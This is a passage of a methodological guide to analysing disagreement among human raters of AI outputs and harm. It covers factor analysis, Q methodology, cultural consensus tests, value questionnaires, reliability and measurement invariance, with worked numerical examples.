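Some raters tend to agree with whatever they read. If every item asks how harmful something is, subtracting each rater's average removes the effect of this habit. This fails when half the statements are worded the other way and the researcher reverses those answers before subtracting. On a seven-point scale, a rater who gives a 5 to both "this answer is harmful" and "this answer is safe" ends up with a 5 and a 3. These average to a neutral 4, so subtracting the average leaves the habit in the data as a difference between the two kinds of statement. Subtracting the average before reversing the answers avoids this, provided the habit is equally strong for both kinds.

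Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, separated a similar habit from more specific disagreements. In a dataset in which 82 raters could choose several emotions for each text, they compared the number of labels each rater chose with the average number chosen by others who read the same texts. This measures how freely a person applies labels, not where that person draws the line between two related emotions.

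In their other data, three assistants labelled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them named an emotion for only 184. Counting the blanks as "no emotion" would make this assistant's view seem very unusual. Öhman and colleagues instead kept blanks separate from explicit choices of "no emotion".

### Rotation and names

When there are two or more factors, the data do not determine them completely. Suppose a panel judges equal numbers of requests about drugs, privacy and insults, and the analysis finds two factors. The researcher can rotate them by 45 degrees:

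| Requests about | Loadings before rotation | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 7 and 7 | 9.9 and 0 |
| Privacy | 7 and −7 | 0 and 9.9 |
| Insults | −14 and 0 | −9.9 and −9.9 |

If the researcher rotates the rater scores too, the rotated and unrotated versions reproduce every remainder equally well. A researcher looking at the unrotated version might name the factors "practical danger versus offence" and "drugs versus privacy". After rotation, one factor contrasts drugs with insults and the other contrasts privacy with insults. No further analysis of the same ratings can show which description is correct.

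Researchers usually choose a rotation using a standard rule. The most common, varimax, favours loadings that are either large or close to zero because they are easier to interpret. In this example it would keep the unrotated version. Promax also allows the factors to correlate, which seems more realistic for moral views, but neither rule uses any information about how people think.

Researchers name a factor by looking for what the items with the largest positive and negative loadings have in common. Sometimes this isn't clear. Li and colleagues reduced the PluriHarms raters' psychological traits to three factors, which they called "weakly interpretable", and described one as a loose contrast between tendencies related to authority and to universalism. A tentative description like this is more useful than a confident name. Researchers who want to rely on a name can test it by using it to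 predict the loadings of new items before anyone rates them.

### Factoring people with Q methodology

Psychologists usually correlate items with each other across people. In Q methodology, which William Stephenson developed, researchers correlate people with each other across items, so each factor represents a typical way of ordering the items. Participants sort statements into columns that each hold a fixed number. Everyone's answers therefore have the same average and spread, which removes differences in strictness and scale use.

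Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wanted a human standard to compare language models with. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, they had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, by how much priority each deserved. The end columns held eight statements each and the middle one 28. The researchers found three factors using principal components, parallel analysis, a scree plot and varimax rotation, and named them "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The clearest examples of these factors were 22, 8 and 5 people, respectively.

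To check whether the result depended on any one person, the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out each participant in turn. On average, the new factors correlated with the originals at 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950. This is weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest, because each repetition kept 34 of the 35 participants. Even so, leaving out one participant lowered the third factor's correlation to 0.751, so that factor, which has only five clear examples, may be unstable. Splitting the sample in half or recruiting new people would be a harder test. The participants came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old.

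The factor names are also debatable. The typical sort for "Empathic Protection" puts understanding other people's feelings in the top column. It puts the statement that a society with a lot of homelessness and hunger is failing morally in the bottom column, which the instructions described as "extremely unacceptable". People who sorted this way may reject blaming society, or they may only have cared more about other statements. Most people would endorse most of the 140 statements, but everyone had to put 56 of them in the negative columns.

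Correlating people also leaves the item averages in the data. In the invented table, raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.60 because both score A and B above C and D. Subtracting the item averages changes the correlation to −1. A large first factor in a Q study, such as one with 22 of 35 people, may therefore partly reflect priorities that nearly everyone shares.

### Testing whether a panel shares one standard

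Sometimes the shared ordering is what a researcher wants to know about, for example before combining a panel's answers into one. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory for anthropologists, who often ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. In their model, person r knows a proportion D_r of the answers and guesses the rest from L options. The probability that r and another person s give the same answer is

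$$P(\text{match}) = D_r D_s + \frac{1 - D_r D_s}{L}$$

With true-or-false questions, we can estimate D_r D_s by doubling the proportion of matching answers and subtracting 1, which gives the pair's corrected agreement. Two students who gave the same answer to 27 of 40 questions (a proportion of 0.675) have a corrected agreement of 0.35. If the model is right, every pair's corrected agreement is a product of two numbers, which is the pattern that a single factor produces. The first eigenvalue of the agreement table should then be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first factor.

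Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. They estimated how much each student knew without using the answer key, and these estimates correlated 0.93 with estimates from the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on one about the star of *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong.

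Researchers conventionally treat a panel as sharing one standard if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second, but this cut-off is rough. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios between 2.62 and 2.81 for four of its eight datasets, yet the consensus model performed well on them. The number of questions also matters because the agreement between each pair of raters is averaged over them. Susan Weller advised using at least twenty questions, as quoted in material from Lehigh University.

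More seriously, a panel can pass the test and still contain a strong pattern of disagreement. The correlations between the four invented raters have eigenvalues of 3.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 4, although the raters form two pairs with opposite patterns. Adding a question about the weather and a request for a bomb recipe would raise the ratio further, even if the raters disagreed just as much about the other items. Passing the test means only that the shared ordering is large compared with the disagreement, which may still be important.

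The same thing happens with real data. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the test to AI personas choosing between two outcomes in moral dilemmas, with a panel of four personas for each of 20 countries. The median ratio was above 22, yet the personas split on about one dilemma in ten, and on up to one in three in some countries. *What makes partnerships work*, a study of people's beliefs about partnerships, found a ratio of 2.96 and concluded that there was an overall consensus. But the agreement left over after removing the first factor suggested that subgroups held their own variations of the shared beliefs.

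Other checks can supplement the ratio. *Physician professionalism* treats negative scores on the first factor as a sign of more than one subgroup, but accepts them if fewer than 5% of participants have them. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose an alternative measure of how well the consensus model fits. Researchers who expect several standards can use a model that allows for them, as *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) does.

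For value judgements, the theory has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method. It weights people by their agreement with the majority, under the name "competence". Romney and colleagues assumed that the questions were "part of a shared belief system, not idiosyncratic preferences", which is in doubt when people judge harm. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, likewise warn that a higher score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

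One study compared people's answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries with answers from ten language models. The models' consensus matched the human consensus on 80% to 88% of the questions about corruption, but the models' first factor explained 12 to 23 percentage points more of the variance than the human first factor did. On questions about happiness, in the countries with less ethnic diversity, the models' first factor explained about 31 points less. A panel of AI models can therefore appear either more or less united than the people it is supposed to represent.

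### Yes-or-no ratings and two groups of raters

To avoid the false factors that yes-or-no answers create, researchers can use item response models with several dimensions. These extend the one-dimensional models of strictness by assuming that a continuous judgement lies behind each answer, and that the rater says yes when it passes a threshold. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, used the form

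$$P(y_{ri} = 1) = \Phi(\lambda_{r1}\theta_{i1} + \lambda_{r2}\theta_{i2} + \dots - \gamma_r)$$

Φ converts the total into a probability using the normal curve. Each θ is a comment's score, or position, on a factor. Each λ is a rater's loading on a factor, or how strongly the rater's answers depend on it, and γ is the rater's threshold.

Ten people labelled 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.389). All ten agreed that 23.8% of the comments were not racist and that 5.2% were. Strictness varied greatly, with one rater calling 379 comments racist and another 1,575. Even if those two had ranked the comments identically from least to most racist, their labels would have correlated at only 0.36. Part of the low agreement therefore comes from different thresholds for calling a comment racist.

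Cucco and colleagues estimated the number of factors from the data but required each rater's ratings to depend on only one factor. They found two factors, correlated at 0.60, with six raters on one and four on the other. They conclude that a single scale of racism cannot describe all ten raters. The comments that the two groups rated differently contained more political words, as one would expect if the groups disagreed about where harsh opinion becomes racism. But the paper compares the fit of only correlated and uncorrelated factors, so it doesn't show how much worse a single factor would have fit.

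The two groups also have much in common. Two factors that correlate at 0.60 can be redescribed as one shared dimension, which accounts for 80% of their combined variance, and one contrast, which accounts for the other 20%. The published estimates imply that the underlying judgements of two raters would correlate at about 0.72 on average within a group and 0.43 between groups. These correlations give an eigenvalue ratio of about 3.7, which by the usual convention is high enough to treat the ten raters as sharing one standard. They fit both descriptions, two groups and one shared standard, because they mostly agree about which comments are worse but differ consistently on some of them.

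The 3,000 comments provide a lot of information about these ten people but very little about anyone else. Even if the raters had been a random sample, finding six of ten in one group would be compatible with that group making up anywhere from 26% to 88% of the population. A view held by one person in five would have an 11% chance of being absent from the panel and a 38% chance of being held by at most one rater, which isn't enough to establish a shared factor. The actual raters had similar backgrounds, which makes it even more likely that the panel missed some views.

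### Dimensions and groups

A factor can appear whether raters form two camps or vary along a continuum. In the invented table they form two camps, because every rater has a score of +1 or −1. In a larger panel, many people could have scores near zero. If the scores follow a bell curve and a researcher divides the panel in the middle, the average scores of the two halves will differ by 1.6 standard deviations. The halves will look like distinct groups, although two raters on either side of the line may have almost identical scores.

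The model that Cucco and colleagues used cannot settle whether their groups are real in this sense. It requires each rater to depend on one factor, so it would put someone influenced equally by both into one group or the other. Testing for groups requires a model that lets each rater depend on both factors to any degree, and then checking whether the raters' scores leave a gap in the middle. Ten scores are too few to show such a gap convincingly.

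If raters fall into two camps, a developer could reasonably describe each camp's average view. But if they lie along a continuum, two averages describe hardly anyone, and it is better to give each rater a score for their position on it.

### Tables with many gaps

Researchers cannot directly decompose the table from a sparse design, because most of its cells are empty. Filling the gaps with zeros or averages pulls the factors towards those invented values. Regularised matrix factorization uses only the ratings that exist. For one factor, it looks for the values that minimise

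$$\sum_{\text{observed } r,i} (y_{ri} - \mu - a_i - b_r - f_r\ell_i)^2 + h\left(\sum_r f_r^2 + \sum_i \ell_i^2\right)$$

The first part is the error in the known ratings, where μ, a and b still stand for the overall average, the item and the rater's strictness. The second part penalises large scores and loadings, and h sets the strength of the penalty. Software typically holds the loadings fixed while it improves the scores, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle.

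The penalty keeps the estimated scores of people with few ratings near zero. Suppose a rater's true score is +1, the items have loadings of +10 or −10, and h is 500. Even without noise, the estimated score would be 0.17 after one rating, 0.67 after ten and 0.89 after forty. Researchers choose both h and the number of factors by testing which values best predict hidden cells. Some reward models that adapt to individual raters use related methods, as do the public platforms Community Notes and Polis.

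A penalty can't make up for a lack of shared items, as in D3CODE. The method also works best when the gaps in the ratings are random. If people choose what to rate, as PRISM's raters did when they started their own conversations, those who care about a topic will rate more answers about it, and a factor may partly reflect what they chose to discuss.

### Factoring rating criteria

In some studies, people rate each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, tone and safety. Factoring these criteria addresses how many qualities the raters distinguish, which is a different question from why they disagree.

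In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) extracted factors this way in a pilot study for HUMAINE, which compares AI models based on people's preferences. They asked 514 people in the United States to complete six everyday tasks, each with a different model, and to rate the experience on 30 criteria. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1. Solutions with three or five factors were impossible because the factors explained more than 100% of the variance of some criterion.

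The researchers had expected five qualities, including task effectiveness and reasoning. When they fitted a five-factor model, some estimated correlations between factors exceeded 1, the maximum for a true correlation. The estimate for effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. Raters who found an answer effective almost always found it well reasoned too, so the data gave no basis for separating the two.

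Petrova and colleagues chose four groups of criteria, covering task performance, interaction, communication, and trust and safety. They support the choice with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the criteria in a group go together, which ranged from 0.893 to 0.969. The value of 0.969, for the eight task performance criteria, corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.80. But high alphas don't show that the groups are distinct, because alpha would also be high if all 30 criteria measured the same thing.

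The criteria could have merged for several reasons. A good model may be good at everything, or people may form one overall impression and repeat it 30 times. Strictness may also contribute, since a lenient rater will give high scores on every criterion, and the paper doesn't describe subtracting each person's average. Each participant rated six conversations, so the researchers could do this and see whether the criteria separate.

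Experts can have the same difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the three psychiatrists' ratings of a harm's severity and likelihood correlated at 0.914, although a severe harm may be very unlikely. Yet they differed widely in how closely their ratings of empathy followed their ratings of boundaries. Pooling raters before factoring the criteria would average away that difference, so comparing each rater's correlations first is worthwhile.

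## Choosing and checking a value questionnaire

A value questionnaire can help test whether a researcher's name for a factor fits. If raters with high scores on a supposed "authority" factor also report caring about obedience and tradition, the name becomes more plausible. But a weak correlation may mean only that the questionnaire measures the value badly, or that groups of raters understand its questions differently.

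### Schwartz's value surveys

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict.

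*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* contains four instruments. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents directly rate how important each value is. The other three are versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The newest version has 57 items and divides Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones. One item, reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, describes a woman who thinks it is important to look after nature. Researchers can also combine the 19 values into four broad ones (openness to change, conservation, self-transcendence and self-enhancement), as *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* does.

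The 21-question version has three questions for universalism and two for every other value. Each question combines two statements, and a respondent may agree with only one of them. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a replacement with one statement per question.

Researchers average each person's answers for each value. Because some people rate nearly everything as important, GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting the person's average over all the questions from each value score. Suppose one rater scores 5.5 for security and averages 5.0 overall, while another scores 4.5 and averages 3.5. The first has the higher raw score, but the centred scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so security matters more to the second rater relative to other values. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's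 reason for centring, which is that trade-offs between values are what influence behaviour.

Borg and Bardi argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful. In simulations reported in Rudnev's *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (2021), centring made value scores more accurate in some conditions, but an earlier version, *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reports that both centring and not centring can cause bias. In a study of harm ratings, centring could hide part of the explanation for strictness, since someone who finds every value important may also find everything harmful. Without centring, differences in how people use the rating scale affect the results unless the study has calibration questions to correct for them. A sensible precaution is to run the analysis both with and without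 centring, as *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* does.

Centring also makes the scores depend on each other, because ten equally weighted centred scores must add up to zero. As a result, even unrelated values will correlate at about −0.11 on average, and a regression can't include all ten scores at once.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, originally divided moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the rest, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if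 nobody is harmed. Both parts use six-point scales, and a foundation's score is the sum or average of its six answers.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, acknowledge that this version's five factors fit the data less well than researchers usually require, and that its scores are often unreliable, especially outside Western countries. They also report that translators into Farsi had difficulty with a statement that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural". De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-question Dutch version to 1,496 students and didn't find the five factors in their answers.

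Atari and colleagues started again with 116 new statements and kept 36 for the second version. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. This version splits fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality. People who score high on equality think society would have fewer problems if incomes were the same, while people who score high on proportionality think harder workers should end up with more money. The correlation between the two averaged 0.21 across 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so they are not opposites. D3CODE's raters answered this version.

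The second version also has weaknesses. Four of its six equality statements mention money or income, so a low score may reveal little about whether a rater objects to discrimination. Some purity statements are only weakly related to the rest of their scale. Earlier research also suggests that loyalty to one's country and loyalty to one's group may be separate. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test this.

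### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Psychologists have often measured utilitarian judgement with dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save several. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) objects that these dilemmas measure only willingness to harm, which is higher in people with psychopathic traits.

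Its alternative, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has nine statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure "impartial beneficence". One of these is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four measure "instrumental harm", and include the statement that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

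The two subscales correlated only weakly, so researchers should usually report them separately. A rater who averages 6 on beneficence and 1.5 on harm has the same overall average, 4, as one who averages 2.4 on beneficence and 6 on harm. The first might worry about every vulnerable person who could send an AI the self-harm request, while the second might accept some risk to those people for the benefit of everyone else.

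All nine statements are worded so that agreeing is the utilitarian answer, so a rater who tends to agree with anything will score high on both subscales. That may have happened in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, which used a Chinese version. Alpha was 0.79 for beneficence, 0.86 for harm and 0.89 for all nine statements together. If answers to every statement varied equally, those figures imply a correlation of about 0.74 between the subscales. Another possible explanation is that the two attitudes are more closely related in that sample.

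### When to write new questions

General instruments often miss the attitude that matters for a particular topic. For example, none of the instruments above has a score for support for free speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) reviews research in which people's judgements of hate speech depended on how much they valued free speech, as well as on their empathy and racial attitudes. In one study, people with more prejudice against Black people were more likely to defend hate speech against them as free speech.

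Purpose-made questions are better when the researcher already suspects what divides the raters and no general instrument measures it. For the PluriHarms requests, the researcher might ask whether adults should be able to obtain information that could hurt them, or how responsible a provider is when somebody misuses an answer. A general instrument is better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, or wants to compare the raters with other populations.

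The questions shouldn't be too close to the rating task. Answers to "Should an AI refuse to discuss drugs?" would probably predict ratings of drug requests very well, but only because the two judgements are nearly the same. A question about whether the law should punish drug use would better explain why raters disagree, even if the answers predicted their ratings less well.

New questions also need testing. The Oxford scale began with 94 statements. Eleven philosophers reviewed them, and 960 people then answered the 77 that remained. A single rating study needs less testing. Researchers could perhaps try 15 questions on people who won't take part in the main study and keep the best six or eight.

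### Reliability and the cost of short forms

The usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions, k, and their average correlation with each other, r̄:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report alphas for 1,282 Norwegians who answered the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They were 0.62 for care, 0.64 for fairness, 0.71 for loyalty, 0.68 for authority and 0.72 for purity. More than a third of the variance in the care scores is therefore error. With six questions, an alpha of 0.62 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.21, and the formula predicts what other lengths would achieve:

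| Questions about care | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The 20-question version, which Li and colleagues gave to the PluriHarms raters, has four questions per foundation. The prediction of 0.52 assumes that these four are typical of the original six, and it may be too low because designers of short forms try to keep the best questions. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* presents 10- and 20-question versions of Schwartz's 40-question survey, developed on 38,049 people and checked on another 29,143. The short versions reproduced the size and pattern of the longer survey's correlations. That is encouraging for research on large groups, but one question per value still gives only a rough score for any one rater.

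Reliability varies widely between instruments and between the scores from a single instrument:

| Instrument | Questions per score | Reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, narrow values | 3 | 0.59 to 0.87 | *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* |
| The same, four broad values | 12 to 18 | 0.81 to 0.90 | *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* |
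| First Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 6 | 0.62 to 0.72 | Andersen and Dichas |
| Second Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 6 | 0.73 to 0.95 | Atari and colleagues |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, Chinese version | 4 or 5 | 0.79 and 0.86 | *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* |

The figures for the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire are omegas, which resemble alpha but don't assume that every question measures the foundation equally well.

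High reliability isn't always a good sign. The equality scale is reliable partly because two of its statements are nearly the same. One is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and the other is that society would have fewer problems if incomes were equal. A tendency to agree with everything also raises alpha, because it makes answers to different questions correlate. Alpha is calculated from a single session, so it can't show whether a person would give the same answers a month later.

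### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for estimating what a correlation would be if error in the two measures didn't pull it towards zero:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}}$$

Suppose a care score has a reliability of 0.6, a rater score on a harm factor has a reliability of 0.7, and the two correlate at 0.26. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.26 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.26 / 0.648, or about 0.40.

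The correction doesn't improve prediction, because the researcher still has only the error-prone scores. These explain 0.26², or about 7%, of the variance in the measured rater scores. Explaining the 16% implied by a correlation of 0.40 would require perfect measurement. The corrected figure does show how much a better questionnaire could help. Raising the questionnaire's reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the expected correlation from 0.26 to 0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.30.

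Correcting the correlation also widens its confidence interval. With 100 raters, an observed correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.43, and dividing both ends by 0.648 gives 0.10 to 0.67. The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If some raters tend to choose high numbers on both measures, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

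The same formula can test whether two scores measure different things. In the Norwegian data, correction raises the correlation between care and fairness from 0.61 to 0.97, and the correlation between loyalty and authority from 0.67 to 0.96. With this questionnaire, a researcher could hardly tell whether a rater's judgements follow from care or from fairness. Combining care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and purity, gives two scores with reliabilities of about 0.77 and 0.87, which would suit a small rating study better than five less reliable ones.

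### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a question or factor works in the same way in different groups. It is easiest to define with a model of one answer:

$$x_{ri} = \nu_i + \ell_i f_r + u_{ri}$$

Here x_ri is rater r's answer to question i. As in the factor model for ratings, f_r is the rater's position, ℓ_i is the loading and u_ri is the remainder, or error. The intercept ν_i is the answer expected from someone whose position is zero. Researchers fit the model to two or more groups and require more and more of its parameters to match across the groups.

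| Level | What must match between groups | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | Whether the same factors exist |
| Weak, or metric | Loadings as well | How strongly the factor is related to other things |
| Strong, or scalar | Intercepts as well | The groups' averages on the factor |
| Strict | Error variances as well | The spread and correlations of raw scores |

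Differential item functioning is the same problem in a single question: people from different groups answer it differently even though they hold the value equally strongly. For example, one of the purity statements compares the body to a temple. If religious raters scored it one point higher than equally purity-minded raters who aren't religious, this would create a false gap between the groups' averages of 0.17 points on a six-question scale, or 0.5 points on a two-question short form that includes it.

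The temple statement did vary more between countries than any other purity statement. Atari and colleagues used a method that tolerates small differences, and accepted a foundation if no more than 25% of its loadings or intercepts differed noticeably. Purity failed, with 39.5% of its intercepts differing, and loyalty barely passed at 24.6%. Researchers can therefore compare countries on care with some confidence but should be cautious about purity. For Schwartz's 21-question survey, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* cites research that could distinguish only seven values across countries. The loadings for these values matched but the intercepts didn't, so comparing countries' averages may be misleading.

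A study with 100 raters is too small to test any of this well, so it will have to rely on published results for similar groups. Invariance can also fail within a country. The 20-question Dutch questionnaire that De Buck and Pauwels tested didn't reach even weak invariance between men and women.

### Age, personality and hate speech

Sang and Stanton applied these tests to judgements of hate speech. Their scale measures how raters see a post rather than what raters value. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers and had ten experts sort the resulting themes and write questions. This produced 39 statements about a post, for example that it encourages violence. The study had 170 raters but only two posts, one hateful and one neutral.

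Factor analysis reduced the scale to 13 statements on five factors: violence, fear of a group, groundless accusation, moral violation, and a mixture of harmful impact, insult and slander. Three correlations between factors were above 0.75. Sang and Stanton attribute this partly to having only two posts and think it is too early to merge the factors.

To compare age groups, Sang and Stanton fitted the model to 143 raters aged 18 to 33 and 27 older ones. Requiring equal loadings and intercepts didn't make the fit significantly worse (p = 0.36 and 0.82), but requiring equal error variances did (p < 0.001), because of the violence and groundless accusation factors. Unequal error variances mean that one group's answers were more scattered around what the factors predict, not that the group found the posts more violent. The tests therefore don't support Sang and Stanton's conclusion that older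 people hold different beliefs about such content. Because the data passed strong invariance, they could have compared the groups' averages, but they don't report doing so. The model also has 49 parameters for each group, far too many to estimate reliably from 27 people.

For personality, the raters answered a ten-question inventory of five traits, and Sang and Stanton split them at the median of each trait. They found differences in these factors:

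| Trait | Factors that differed between high and low scorers |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Fear of a group, groundless accusation |
| Agreeableness | Fear of a group, groundless accusation |
| Conscientiousness | Fear of a group, violence |
| Neuroticism | Fear of a group, violence |
| Openness | Violence |

The study reports every step of the analysis for only one personality result, conscientiousness and violence. The intercepts differed slightly (p = 0.047) and the error variances more clearly (p = 0.003). A difference in intercepts would mean that conscientious raters answered at least one question differently from other raters who saw the post as equally violent. But the analysis tested five traits on several factors, with three steps for each, so a few p-values just below 0.05 are likely by chance. The study shows how to run a multi-group analysis, but it is weak evidence that age or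 personality changes what people consider hateful.

### Stated values and choices

Even a reliable questionnaire records only what people report valuing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared people's questionnaire answers with their choices in scenarios. The study recruited 55 people in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants answered Schwartz's 40-question survey, then chose one of four actions in each of about 107 scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. Language models had written each action to express a different value. In one scenario, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to a new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, and the mother wants to be consulted first. She could insist on a say in all such plans, propose a meeting, focus on the boy's enjoyment or appeal to family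 traditions.

The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41, which Huang and colleagues describe as a gap between knowing and acting. It appears to compare the group's mean questionnaire score for each of the ten values with how often the group chose actions expressing that value. If so, the correlation rests on ten points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.30 to 0.83.

A correlation between averages also doesn't show whether a person's questionnaire predicts that person's choices. If nearly everyone rates benevolence above power and chooses benevolent actions more often, the average profiles will match, even if the people who rate benevolence highest aren't the ones who choose those actions most. Conversely, proposing a meeting may be the most popular choice because it is good advice, whatever people value. That would weaken the match without showing that anyone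 had acted against their values.

Some of the mismatch must also be noise. When participants saw five scenarios again in the same session, with the options in a different order, they made the same choice 69.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers could test what the questionnaire reveals about individuals by correlating people's scores for each value with how often they chose actions expressing it. With 47 people, each of the ten correlations would have a standard error of about 0.15, so only fairly strong links would be detectable.

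## How much questionnaires explain of raters' differences

Testing whether a questionnaire explains why individuals disagree requires linking each person's answers to that person's own ratings. Most published links are weak, partly because the questionnaires do explain little and partly because of how researchers measure success. A questionnaire can account for all the systematic disagreement in a panel and still explain only a sixth of the variance in the ratings, or none of it if the model omits one term.

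### Traits, items and their products

Let x_r be rater r's score on a trait, such as respect for authority, and let z_i be a feature of item i, such as how sexual a request is. The model is

$$y_{ri} = \mu + \beta x_r + \gamma z_i + \delta x_r z_i + a_i + b_r + e_{ri}$$

The main effect of the trait, β, is how much higher people rate everything for each extra point on the trait. The effect of the feature, γ, is how much higher an average rater scores items that have more of it. The interaction, δ, is how much more strongly people react to the feature for each extra point on the trait. The baselines a_i and b_r, which statisticians call random effects, now include only the differences between items and between raters that the feature and the trait don't explain.

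Suppose a questionnaire gives raters 1 and 3 in the invented table a score of +1, and raters 2 and 4 a score of −1. Each pair has one rater who averages 60 and one who averages 40, so the score's main effect is zero. However, the remainders left after subtracting the rater and item averages divide the raters into the same two pairs. If z is +1 for items A and C and −1 for items B and D, an interaction coefficient of 10 reproduces all sixteen remainders. With this interaction, the questionnaire explains all of the patterned variance, which is 100 out of a total variance of 600.

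How impressive this sounds depends on the denominator of R², the share of variance explained:

| Denominator | Variance | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All variation in the ratings | 600 | 17% |
| All disagreement between raters | 200 | 50% |
| Strictness | 100 | 0% |
| Patterned disagreement | 100 | 100% |

The first figure also depends on the items, as the ICC does, and would rise to 100/250, or 40%, with contested items whose averages had a variance of only 50. A questionnaire's R² should therefore be calculated as a share of the variance it could in principle explain, which is strictness for a main effect and stable patterned disagreement for an interaction. If repeated ratings show that 25 of the 100 for patterned disagreement is momentary noise, the stable part is 75. An interaction that explains 60 then explains 80% of the stable part, but only 10% of the original total variance.

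Crossing patterns like this also occur in real data. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others in which more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores to anti-Black statements but higher scores to posts in African American English. In a dataset with both kinds of post, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no main effect of politics.

A model can only detect an interaction between a rater's trait and an item feature if the researcher has included the right feature. Fitting a separate slope for every item avoids having to guess the feature, but with 150 items it adds 150 coefficients for each trait. Researchers need fewer coefficients if they first find the factors in the ratings and then use the questionnaire to predict each rater's factor score, which already combines that rater's reactions to many items.

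### When a baseline is missing

Suppose 100 raters each judge 150 items, and the ratings have a variance of 400 from items, 100 from raters' strictness and 100 from everything else. A trait unrelated to the ratings will still have an estimated effect other than zero, because raters who score high on it will happen to be somewhat stricter or more lenient than those who score low. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its effect is √(100/100), or about 1 point. A model without rater baselines treats all 15,000 ratings as separate evidence about the trait, so it gives a standard error of √(200/15,000), or 0.12. A chance effect of 1 point then appears to be almost nine standard errors from zero.

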